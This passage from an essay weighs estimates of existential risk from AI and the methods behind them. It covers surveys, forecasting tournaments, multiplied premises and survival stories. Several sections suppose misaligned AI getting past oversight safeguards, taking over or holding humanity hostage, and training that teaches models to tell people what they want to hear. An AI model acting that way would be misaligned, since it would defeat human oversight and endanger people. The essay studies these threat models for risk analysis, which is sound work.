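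That autumn Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences, and asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Bengio cites this survey. More recent human estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for which a panel answered questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026. In November Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the question from the survey of researchers, word for word.

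| Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 2023 | 11 sceptics | Extinction or permanent collapse from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| 2023 | 11 worried participants | Extinction or permanent collapse from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
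| 2026 | Expert panel | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow to 2030 | 2% |
| 2026 | Expert panel | The same catastrophe, if progress is rapid to 2030 | 10% |
| 2026 | 241 language models | The researchers' question from 2023 | 10% |

The estimates differ partly because the questions differed. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, whereas the catastrophe in the 2026 survey could leave billions alive. Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the tournament's figures for a catastrophe of that size as 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters, several times their figures for extinction. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction also more than quadrupled when they assumed that advanced AI would arrive, so their low estimate partly reflected doubt about that first premise.

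But people also disagree widely when they answer the same question. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Discussion hardly helps. Over their eight weeks in 2023, the sceptics moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group from 25% to 20%, although each side could summarise the other's arguments well. They looked for events before 2030 that might bring their estimates closer together, but expected one of the best candidates to narrow the 23-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical member of the worried group by only about one percentage point. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps, which the worried group was readier to rely on. So the estimates differ partly because people disagree about long chains of premises,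 and collecting more estimates won't resolve that disagreement.

The two groups were much closer on a broader question about the probability of severe harm, including a collapse in population or well-being, over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%.

The way a question is asked can change the answers in ways that make little sense. Grace and colleagues asked another group of researchers for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. The median was 10%, twice the figure for AI advances in general, though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause either outcome. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made a similar mistake about Poland. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates who first saw the odds of some rare events gave estimates of the risk from AI almost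 a million times lower than those who didn't.

Who answers also matters. Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of an audience at Harvard, most of whom presumably came because the subject interested them. Their median answer to nearly the same question was about 50% before the event.

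The language models' estimates vary much less than the researchers'. The middle 90% ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. This agreement is weak evidence because the models learned from much of the same text, probably including reports of the 2023 survey, so their estimates aren't independent. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

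### Whether a good record helps

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be marked by 2025. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

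Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone who insists on using the estimates to prefer those of the superforecasters. That advice now looks doubtful for AI. Their broader point has held up better. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and the institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on existential risk.

They do support forecasts of specific AI milestones, which people can check within a few years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on four benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, which tests computer hacking. More distant milestones are harder to forecast. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, but an AI solved one of those problems, Navier-Stokes,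 about three years later.

This doesn't show that the researchers were also too optimistic about extinction. Although the 2026 panel's estimates rise with faster progress, a forecaster who is wrong about how soon AI will prove theorems can still be right about whether people can control it.

### The missing quadrant

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to reject limits on AI development and adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They set out a fuller position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By calling AI "normal", they were rejecting the habit of treating it as a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

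They have since conceded a good deal about the technology. On 10 November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, a research organisation they are starting with their colleague Rishi Bommasani. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and want to measure how close it is. They stress that AI does much better on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

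The quadrant in the title comes from a chart that sorts people by whether they take AI's power seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI executives accept the power but ignore the obstacles, as when they predict a century of progress in a few years. Kapoor and colleagues think some of the industry's fiercest critics make the same mistake, because these critics see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. Other people recognize the obstacles but want to keep existing institutions as they are.

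Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously. Even if AI discovers new drugs very quickly, patients will still wait years for clinical trials. Many sceptics would end the discussion there, but Kapoor and colleagues would also ask whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing, and how regulators would have to change to allow it.

They take the same approach to danger. They expect very capable models to be widely available, so they don't want to rely only on training models to behave or keeping them away from criminals. They also want society to be able to absorb attacks and accidents and recover from them, which they call resilience and consider the most neglected defence. Courts, regulators and other institutions help keep society stable while AI spreads, but need serious reform to continue doing so.

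Their programme rests on forecasts, even though it doesn't require a p(doom). They predict that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects, and that prediction has no close precedent either. The pace could be very different if AI learned to run laboratories and factories by itself. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that they would support making a safe transition to human-level AI a global priority if they believed a popular forecast that machines would match people before 2040. They dismissed the forecast because the forecasting site Metaculus had defined matching people by exam results. So a high enough probability of the right event would change their priorities too.

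### Setting a priority without a number

Price replies that nobody can avoid using rough probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had no large trials to draw on either. People who manage risks often have to make decisions using imprecise and disputed probabilities.

A budget can imply a probability even if nobody writes one down. Suppose the hypothetical $1 billion programme described earlier would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, while the charity could save 200,000 lives with the same money. Eight billion people are alive, so the programme would do more good than the charity if the risk is above one in 4,000. An official who chooses the charity because the danger seems too speculative is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

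Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government must be able to justify its decisions to the people who lose out from them. They therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict AI. That is a reasonable standard for a ban, but paying for research restricts hardly anyone. In the same essay, they predict that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, in a comment on their site, then called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable. He agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but said they should also help if it is high.

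### When the argument itself may be wrong

Someone who finds the case for concern absurd may put the risk at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a reason not to accept such a figure as it stands. It is the probability of catastrophe given that the argument behind it is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake. If X is the catastrophe, then

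P(X) = P(X given sound) × P(sound) + P(X given unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand, to the total risk. The case where the argument is sound adds less than one in a billion, so the total is still about one in ten thousand, which is a hundred thousand times the original estimate of one in a billion.

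A 1% chance of a serious flaw is a fair assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers escape retraction. Experts make mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. The designers of a 1954 American nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they overlooked a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

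Long arguments for safety have the same weakness as long arguments for danger. Before physicists switched on a particle collider in the United States, some people feared that it might turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter. One paper put the risk below one in 500 million a year, based on an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the paper's estimate of the risk. The collider ran for five years before other researchers found and repaired a gap in the safety case.

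The 1% risk in the event of a flaw is harder to defend. Ord and colleagues admit, discussing a later collider, that people have very little idea what this number should be. Narayanan and Kapoor make the related objection that no model can estimate the risk if the model itself is wrong. But by the same formula, a critic who wants to keep the total below one in a million, given a 1% chance of a flaw, must show that the risk would be under one in ten thousand even if the main argument failed. That seems possible for an alien invasion next year, but it is much harder for AI, where even the sceptics of 2023 put the risk above that level.

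None of this supports a high estimate. An argument may put the risk of doom at 99%, but if it has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 10% if it is, the formula lowers the total to about 81%. A moderate estimate of 5% falls by far fewer percentage points, to 4.2%, with the same chance of a flaw and a 1% risk if the argument is flawed.

### What to do across the whole range

Some measures are worthwhile at every estimate in the table. People reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. If better computer security cost $1 billion a year and prevented a tenth of the 2025 losses, it would save about $2.1 billion a year even if p(doom) were zero. It would also make networks harder for a rogue AI to enter.

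The same panel considered a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Panelists most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure such as power grids. Manual controls for power stations and a duty to report AI accidents would therefore be useful even to people who disagree completely about the risk of extinction.

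Some precautions are useful only on one view of AI. Giving every hospital an AI agent to guard its network makes sense if the main danger is criminals. But if the agents themselves might pursue goals that nobody intended, this would give them access to the networks they could harm. Resilience may also fail against a superintelligence. A backup generator can keep a hospital running through a week-long power cut, but not through a conflict with a machine that plans better than its opponents and can disable the generator. People who think such a conflict is likely will want other precautions as well.

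The choice of estimate matters most for a ban or a long pause. Suppose a pause would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction but delay new medicines and other benefits, a loss equivalent to 20 million lives. (Both figures are invented.) If the risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters thought in 2022, the pause would save about 3 million lives in expectation, which is not enough to justify it. At the AI experts' 3%, it would save 24 million, which is just enough. At the worried group's 20%, it would save 160 million, which far outweighs the loss.

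Values matter as well as probabilities. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) model a planner who weighs the wealth that AI could bring against the chance that it takes over and destroys humanity. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk. If no amount of spending can eliminate the risk, the planner may prefer not to build such AI at all. That can change if the benefit people get from extra wealth has no upper limit, because enough wealth could then make up for the chance of extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, but their result, like Carlsmith's, doesn't show which research would lower the risk.

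If only careful companies obeyed a pause and the pause raised the risk by a tenth, a higher p(doom) would strengthen the case against pausing. Before deciding, governments could develop ways to check whether data centres in other countries have stopped training new models. This would cost far less than a pause and would show whether rivals could be held to one.

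## Does multiplying the premises give too low a number?

Carlsmith multiplied his six probabilities to get 5%, and critics who call the danger negligible also multiply probabilities. Some of the people most worried about AI object to the method itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that he has never reasoned this way and advises others not to. The fallacy is making an event look improbable by listing many stages and giving each too low a conditional probability, or by treating optional stages as required.

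Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, summarises Yudkowsky's account as three errors. When people estimate the probability of a later stage, they don't update enough on the earlier stages having happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, and multiplying enough of them gives almost any outcome a probability close to zero.

Of these, the preference for middling numbers is the easiest to see in the arithmetic. Suppose a cautious person is reluctant to go above 80% and gives every stage that number. Ten stages then give a total of 11%, and twenty give about 1%. The total keeps falling because the person doesn't raise the numbers to make up for the extra stages. If the right total is 80%, ten stages have to average almost 98%, and few people feel entitled to give a number that high ten times in a row.

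### Trump's six stages

The usual example is "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Trump had to get through six stages: an early free-for-all, closer scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the collection of delegates and an endgame. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplies to at most about 2% for all six.

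By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the remaining two. Trump won the nomination.

The market odds are better evidence against the 2% than Trump's victory is, since things with a 2% chance still happen one time in fifty. A candidate who has come through scrutiny, done well in the early votes and outlasted most of his rivals is evidently popular, and popularity also wins delegates. Silver could have seen this in August 2015 by imagining that Trump had already got that far. But replacing 25% with 75% for the last two stages together only raises the total from 1.6% to 4.7%. To reach 20%, the first four stages would have needed an average of 72%, so the forecast also depended on Silver's low estimate of Trump's chances in the early contests.

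*The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is harsher about Jeff Kaufman's web page on cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. The page estimates the chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of many steps. Kaufman replied that his probabilities already took the earlier steps into account, and that he had included only one route to success because he thought it far more likely than the others. If he was right about both, multiplying was reasonable.

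Carlsmith listed much the same dangers beside his own estimate. He worried that he hadn't fully imagined the earlier premises being true, that a general reluctance to give high probabilities would make a longer argument look weaker, and that his conclusion could be true even if some premises were false. But considering fewer premises doesn't make the conclusion more likely, and Carlsmith also warned that someone who uses only two or three, or simply guesses the final probability, may not notice how many things the conclusion requires.

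### A blogger's 2.6%

The best recent test of these ideas is a 2026 dispute between Harms and a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger named five things that could save humanity and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

| What could save humanity | Chance that it does | Chance of doom so far |
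|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| People see a near-disaster and shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The blogger considers 2.6% appallingly high, and says it makes a misaligned superintelligence much more likely to kill you than a car accident. He knows about the multiple-stage fallacy but denies committing it, because he explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. He argues that the stages in the Trump example were closely linked, whereas an AI that is misaligned and has given no warning might still be unable to kill everyone. He adds that people often make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, and forget to multiply at all.

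Harms replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that people can say they are assuming the earlier failures without really imagining them. He went through the stages one at a time.

The 10% chance that superintelligence is never built covers the whole future and includes the possibility of a worldwide ban. Harms points out that Yudkowsky and Soares want such a ban. Their book is about what happens if somebody does build superintelligence, so the chance that nobody will is no objection to it. Including the ban also makes it hard for governments to rely on the 2.6%. That total is low partly because the blogger expects governments to act, so if they relax because of it, a ban becomes less likely and the total is too low.

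The blogger and Harms disagree most about ordinary training. The blogger thinks that rewarding an AI for good behaviour in many situations will probably produce one that wants to behave well. Harms thinks training also instils whatever else happened to earn the reward, such as telling people what they want to hear. He writes that if slaveholders trained an AI by rewarding the answers they liked, it would learn to argue for slavery. He believes today's models look friendly mainly because they are too weak to do much harm.

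One reader of Harms's essay thought this standard too high. The reader argued that an AI that replaces a human worker doesn't have to settle every question in ethics, and that it would be an improvement if it were kinder and more honest than the person it replaced. The reader also noticed that the blogger had used "RLHF", one technique for training AI on human judgements of its answers, as shorthand for current methods in general. Harms agreed that he had aimed too much of his criticism at that technique. This part of the dispute has little to do with multiplication, because someone who estimated the whole risk in one step would still have to decide how well training works.

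Harms has a better case about the second 70%, the probability that more sophisticated alignment methods work if ordinary training has failed. The blogger's reasons for optimism here include rewarding good behaviour and training the AI in many different environments. But those are reasons to expect ordinary training to work, so the blogger has counted the same evidence twice. Harms suggests combining the two stages into one, which gives a 91% probability that people align the AI by one means or another. A reader who would hesitate to say 91% when asked directly should lower at least one of the 70s.

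The hope that people will shut the AI down after a near-disaster also depends on several steps. The AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then keep a proven technology banned more or less forever. Harms cites the blogger's own remark that five steps at 80% each come to only about one in three, and finds 60% far too confident. He thinks governments would more likely respond to a disaster by taking over the research and racing each other. The blogger had cited the reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl, but as Harms says, many countries kept their reactors and some are building new ones.

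Another reader objected that this list of requirements gets the logic backwards, because if doom requires many things to go wrong, any one of them going right is enough for survival. That is true of the blogger's table as a whole, where any of the five safeguards is enough. But this particular safeguard works only if several things go right.

A better objection to Harms is that his five steps risk the same fallacy he accuses the blogger of. Countries that had noticed the danger and united against it would be more likely to win and to keep the ban afterwards. If 80% is right for the first step, some of the later steps should probably have higher probabilities.

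At the last stage, the blogger suggests that an AI might need experiments that it couldn't carry out in secret, or that no cheap technology for killing everyone exists. Harms answers that the earlier stages already assume nobody stops the AI in time, so it might not matter if people saw the experiments. The blogger's first suggestion is a good example of failing to update on the earlier stages. Harms's answer doesn't rule out the second, although Harms thinks robots with ordinary guns might be enough to kill everyone.

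Suppose we accept much of this and give better alignment methods a 40% chance of success, a shutdown 33%, and the AI's inability to win 5%. The blogger's total then becomes 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.67 × 0.95, or about 10%. That is four times the original figure, but still far below the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares express. Even if we also cut the chance that ordinary training works from 70% to 10%, the total only reaches 31%. Near-certainty requires practically every safeguard to have a low chance of success, and pointing out a fallacy can't establish that.

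The 2.6% also covers only the possibility that a misaligned AI defeats humanity. The blogger separately estimates a chance of about 8% that people use AI to cause a catastrophe of the same size, which brings the total to more than 10% if the two don't overlap. Harms adds that even if most superintelligences were well behaved, a single rogue could hold humanity hostage with a weapon nobody can defend against. People might also lose out to AI gradually, through competition, without any war.

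*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) develops that last kind of route. It contrasts a decisive takeover with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which smaller harms from AI slowly weaken the economy and political institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. This could happen even if no AI ever seeks power.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also multiply probabilities, but they ask how humanity could survive the development of very powerful AI. A survival story is one specific way this could happen. They think there are four main survival stories, each facing a different obstacle.

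In the first scenario, called a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and nobody ever builds a dangerous AI. The speed of recent progress and the talent and money behind it count against this scenario. So does the possibility that AI becomes dangerous at roughly human ability.

In the second, a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. The whole world would have to agree, even though each country and company could gain by continuing.

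In the third story, alignment, very powerful AI exists but its goals give it no reason to destroy us. Cappelen and colleagues still expect conflict, because those goals would require some of the same resources people want and because people would try to control the AI.

The fourth is oversight, in which some AIs do want to destroy humanity but people reliably detect and disable them. More powerful AIs require more reliable safeguards, and Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people can keep improving the safeguards fast enough. Even if AI helps to make AI safe, they expect periods when the safeguards can't handle some new ability. They are considering the next few thousand years, so there could be many such periods.

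They compare the four stories to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. Humanity is destroyed if all four stories fail, so they multiply the four probabilities of failure, each given the failures before it. The table shows their results for five imaginary people.

| Person | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Probability of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
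| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist gives each story nine times the chance that the pessimist does, and the pessimist's probability of doom is more than 6,000 times the optimist's. "Doom" here covers both extinction and cases where people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives.

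Cappelen and colleagues argue that their approach puts the burden of proof on the sceptics. People naturally call stories of destruction speculative, but the stories in which humanity survives are speculative too, and a sceptic relies on at least one of them. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a commentary on their article, describes this as reversing the usual reasoning, since decision-makers would start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then ask what might save it.

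This is useful against a critic who only says that the danger is speculative. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is at most a 50% chance that nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI. To keep the risk under 5%, the sceptic must be more than 90% confident that either alignment or oversight will work if someone does build it. That is a definite claim, and others can ask the sceptic to justify it.

It doesn't show that the sceptic is wrong, though. The blogger's table is already a list of survival stories, with five entries instead of four, and it led him to 2.6%. The product rule gives the same total whether we start by assuming destruction or survival, as long as the probabilities are consistent. Carlsmith tried this as well. He rewrote his argument as a list of reasons why things might go well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe, which matches his original 5%. (He had chosen his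 numbers to agree, so this was hardly an independent test.)

A survival story isn't improbable just because it is unproven, and the same is true of a premise in the case for danger. So critics of the four stories have asked Cappelen and colleagues for evidence that powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with people at all. Replying to one critic, Rory Svarc, they argue that people might be unable to deter AIs vastly more powerful than they are, and that over thousands of years even nation-states pose a serious risk of causing a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Cappelen and colleagues therefore have to defend their claims about the obstacles to survival, just as someone arguing in the usual direction, from premises to danger, has to defend the premises.

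Listing survival stories can even make the multiple-stage fallacy worse. A moderate optimist who gives every story a 50% chance gets a 6.25% risk from four stories and 0.4% from eight. Cappelen and colleagues mention several possibilities that don't fit neatly into their four stories, including people merging with AI and rival AIs keeping each other in check. Someone who gave each of these 50% out of modesty would halve the estimated risk each time, until almost none was left.

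The stories can also interfere with each other. Cappelen and colleagues describe a case in which a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nobody is hurt, nobody bans further research, and some years later a more powerful AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned the research in time. They suggest that some researchers should work on making sure that accidents lead to a ban, instead of only trying to prevent accidents. They don't conclude that anyone should allow accidents to happen, since preventing a given accident certainly prevents the harm and may hardly affect the chance of a ban. But the case shows why it would be a mistake to give both oversight and a ban a high probability without considering whether success at one makes the other less likely.

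### Making a danger look too likely

People who think AI is very dangerous can make the same mistake in reverse. Suppose someone lists twenty independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a 5% chance. The chance that at least one happens is then 64%. If each route really deserves 0.5%, it is less than 10%. People are reluctant to say 0.5% because it feels dismissive, just as they are reluctant to say 98%, and here that reluctance raises the total. Simply adding the probabilities overstates the total further if the routes overlap. "AI helps a terrorist release a virus" and "criminals misuse a leaked model" may be partly the same event, and adding their probabilities counts the shared part twice.

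This error is harder to catch than the other one because people seldom write the sum down. They say there are many ways for things to go wrong and leave the listener to imagine a large total.

Harms gives an example in which dividing up time has the same effect. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity has to survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. Putting the chance of survival at 99% for any one year sounds confident, but over a hundred years it implies a 63% chance of dying within the century. Someone who knows nothing special about 2093 has no good reason to prefer 99% to 99.99% for that year, yet if the chance is 99.99% every year, the risk for the whole century is only 1%.

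The argument that oversight must eventually fail depends on small risks building up in this way, which they do if the risk stays the same from year to year. But if the risk is 1% in the first year and falls by a tenth every year as people learn, the total risk is a little under 10%, even over an unlimited number of years. Cappelen and colleagues expect dangerous periods to recur, which is a reason to doubt such a steady decline. But their conclusion that survival is improbable in the long run depends on that further claim.

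A similar mistake can occur with technical problems when the chances of solving them are treated as independent. To draw convincing pictures, a program has to get hands, birds, shadows and colour combinations right, and one could have argued that computers would never manage all of these. Programs learned to draw them all because better training improved many of them at once. A pessimist might say that two dozen things will change when AI becomes stronger than people, and that engineers have to prepare for all of them. If each preparation has a 95% chance of working and the chances are independent, the chance that all of them work is 29%. That figure is too low if one advance would improve many of the preparations.

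The comparison is limited because engineers could try again after early image generators drew hands with seven fingers, whereas there may be nobody left to try again if a safety method fails on a superintelligence. So the pessimist may be right to expect that some preparations will fail together, or that one failure would be fatal. But the pessimist can't get the 29% by assuming that the two dozen problems are independent.

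### When the factors themselves are uncertain

A forecaster who says 50% may have good evidence for 50%, or may have no idea whether the right figure is 5% or 95%. In 2018, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord examined how this kind of uncertainty affects the Drake equation, which Garrett used to estimate the number of civilisations. People who used a single best guess for each factor often got a large number, and then wondered why we see no sign of other civilisations.

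*'Dissolving' AI Risk* describes how they collected published estimates of each factor, picked one estimate per factor at random, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. Some combinations gave enormous numbers of civilisations, but many gave practically none, so an empty sky is unsurprising even though the average is high. Scott Alexander explained this by imagining that God flips a coin and creates ten billion civilisations on heads and none besides ours on tails. The average is five billion, but someone who sees an empty sky can simply conclude that the coin landed tails.

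*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, applied the method to AI. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts, to assume that somebody builds human-level AI and to give six probabilities based on Carlsmith's premises. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe. Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each question, multiplied the six, and did this 5,000 times. The headline figure from these simulations was 1.6%. The risk was below 3% in about half of them and 50% or more in about 5%.

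The results are low because a single small factor greatly reduces the product. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%. Adding a step that is certain leaves the total at 1.3%, and no step can raise it, because no probability can be above 100%. A long chain gives many opportunities to pick a small factor.

This part of the argument is sound, but the 1.6% is a geometric mean, a kind of average. Bates multiplied the odds from the simulations together, took a root, and converted the result to a probability. Readers objected that this is the wrong measure of how likely the catastrophe is. For example, a hospital might assign patients at random to one of two surgeons, one who loses 1% of patients in a certain operation and one who loses 49%. If each operates on a hundred people, fifty of the two hundred die, so a patient who doesn't know which surgeon is on duty has a 25% chance of dying. The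 geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9%, which badly underestimates the danger. The ordinary average of Bates's simulations is about 9.7%, six times the headline figure.

(The earlier 18.7% is higher still because Bates had averaged the answers to each question as odds too, which gives extra weight to answers close to 100%.)

The comparison with the Drake equation is misleading because that equation estimates a quantity, the number of civilisations, while the risk from AI is already a probability. Someone looking at an empty sky wants to know how likely it is that the number is zero, and they can't learn that from the average. But if the risk from AI is equally likely to be 3% or 33%, the probability of catastrophe is the average, 18%. When the factors are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, so uncertainty about the factors doesn't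 lower the total.

Picking each answer from a different person can also make a group look less worried than its members are, because people who are gloomy about one premise are often gloomy about the next. Suppose one expert gives each of two premises a 90% probability and another gives each 10%. Multiplying each expert's own answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging the two experts' answers for each premise first gives 50% twice, for a total of 25%. Mixing the answers at random also gives 25% on average. Bates's respondents also estimated the whole risk directly, and their estimates averaged 23.2%, somewhat above the 18.7% from multiplying.

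Bates says that the spread of the results is more important than any average, and this advice is still sound despite the objection. If the risk is either very low or very high, it is important to find out which. In Bates's survey, the most informative question was whether a misbehaving AI would gain power over nearly everyone or whether people could contain it. Bates also recommends more research on how hard alignment is, and less on when powerful AI will arrive. The method assumes, as Bates acknowledges, that all six steps are required, so it leaves out routes that skip one.

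### Checking a multi-step estimate

Anyone who makes or reads such an estimate can test it by writing a paragraph, before giving a number to a late stage, that describes a world in which the earlier stages have happened. For the blogger's fourth stage, that world contains a superintelligence that resisted both ordinary training and the best methods anyone had. Any reason for hope that contradicts the paragraph should be left out when estimating that stage.

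The next test is to combine stages and see whether the result still seems right. Harms recommends reducing the blogger's five stages to two questions, whether people build superintelligence and whether things turn out fine if they do. The blogger's numbers imply a 2.9% chance of doom if somebody builds it. Harms thinks anyone below 5% is overconfident or uninformed. The blogger is therefore within a factor of two of a figure Harms would accept as reasonable, which is hard to tell when the two argue about the stages separately.

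The blogger can also change one factor at a time to see how much each affects the total. If he lowers the chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence from 10% to zero, the total only rises from 2.6% to 2.9%. If he lowers the chance that better alignment methods work from 70% to 40%, the total doubles. It is therefore much more useful for him to spend time on the evidence for alignment methods than on whether AI progress will stop.

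When several people estimate the premises, each should multiply their own probabilities before anyone averages the results. This preserves any link between an expert's pessimism about one step and their pessimism about the others. The contributors should also separately estimate the probability of routes to the same outcome that the chain leaves out, and check for overlap before adding these probabilities.

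Finally, a forecaster can test the method on events whose outcomes are already known, such as past elections or engineering projects, while somebody else writes the stages and hides the results. If the events that happened keep getting totals like 2%, the forecaster is assigning the stages probabilities that are too low, and should raise them before applying the method to AI.

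## Which premises have been tested?

When Carlsmith made his estimate in 2021, GPT-3 was the best-known language model, and nearly every premise about advanced AI was a prediction. Developers have since built far more capable systems, and how those systems behave is evidence for or against some of the six links in the usual chain. We have the most evidence about the first link and the least about the fifth.

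### Surpassing people

In 2021, the belief that AI would surpass people across a broad range of tasks was an extrapolation. Larger models did better than smaller ones on many short exercises, but nobody could rely on one to do a day's work unsupervised.

The most widely cited measurements since then come from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI. The AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In January, METR estimated the horizon of the first GPT-4, from March 2023, at about three and a half minutes, and that of Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at over five hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,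 2026) reports that by November the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If it kept doubling at that rate, the horizon would reach a full working year in about 22 months.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticised an earlier version of the chart. He objected that 50% is a low standard of reliability and that software is only one kind of work. An AI that can do a 16-hour programming job may still be unable to watch a new film and discuss the plot sensibly. The human times are also uncertain. In January METR had measured them for only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every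 assumption he tried. The horizons themselves were much less certain. If the human times were off by as much as skilled people typically differ from one another, a 27-hour horizon could really be 12 hours or 62.

The models did badly on the newer METR tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new tests of AI useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

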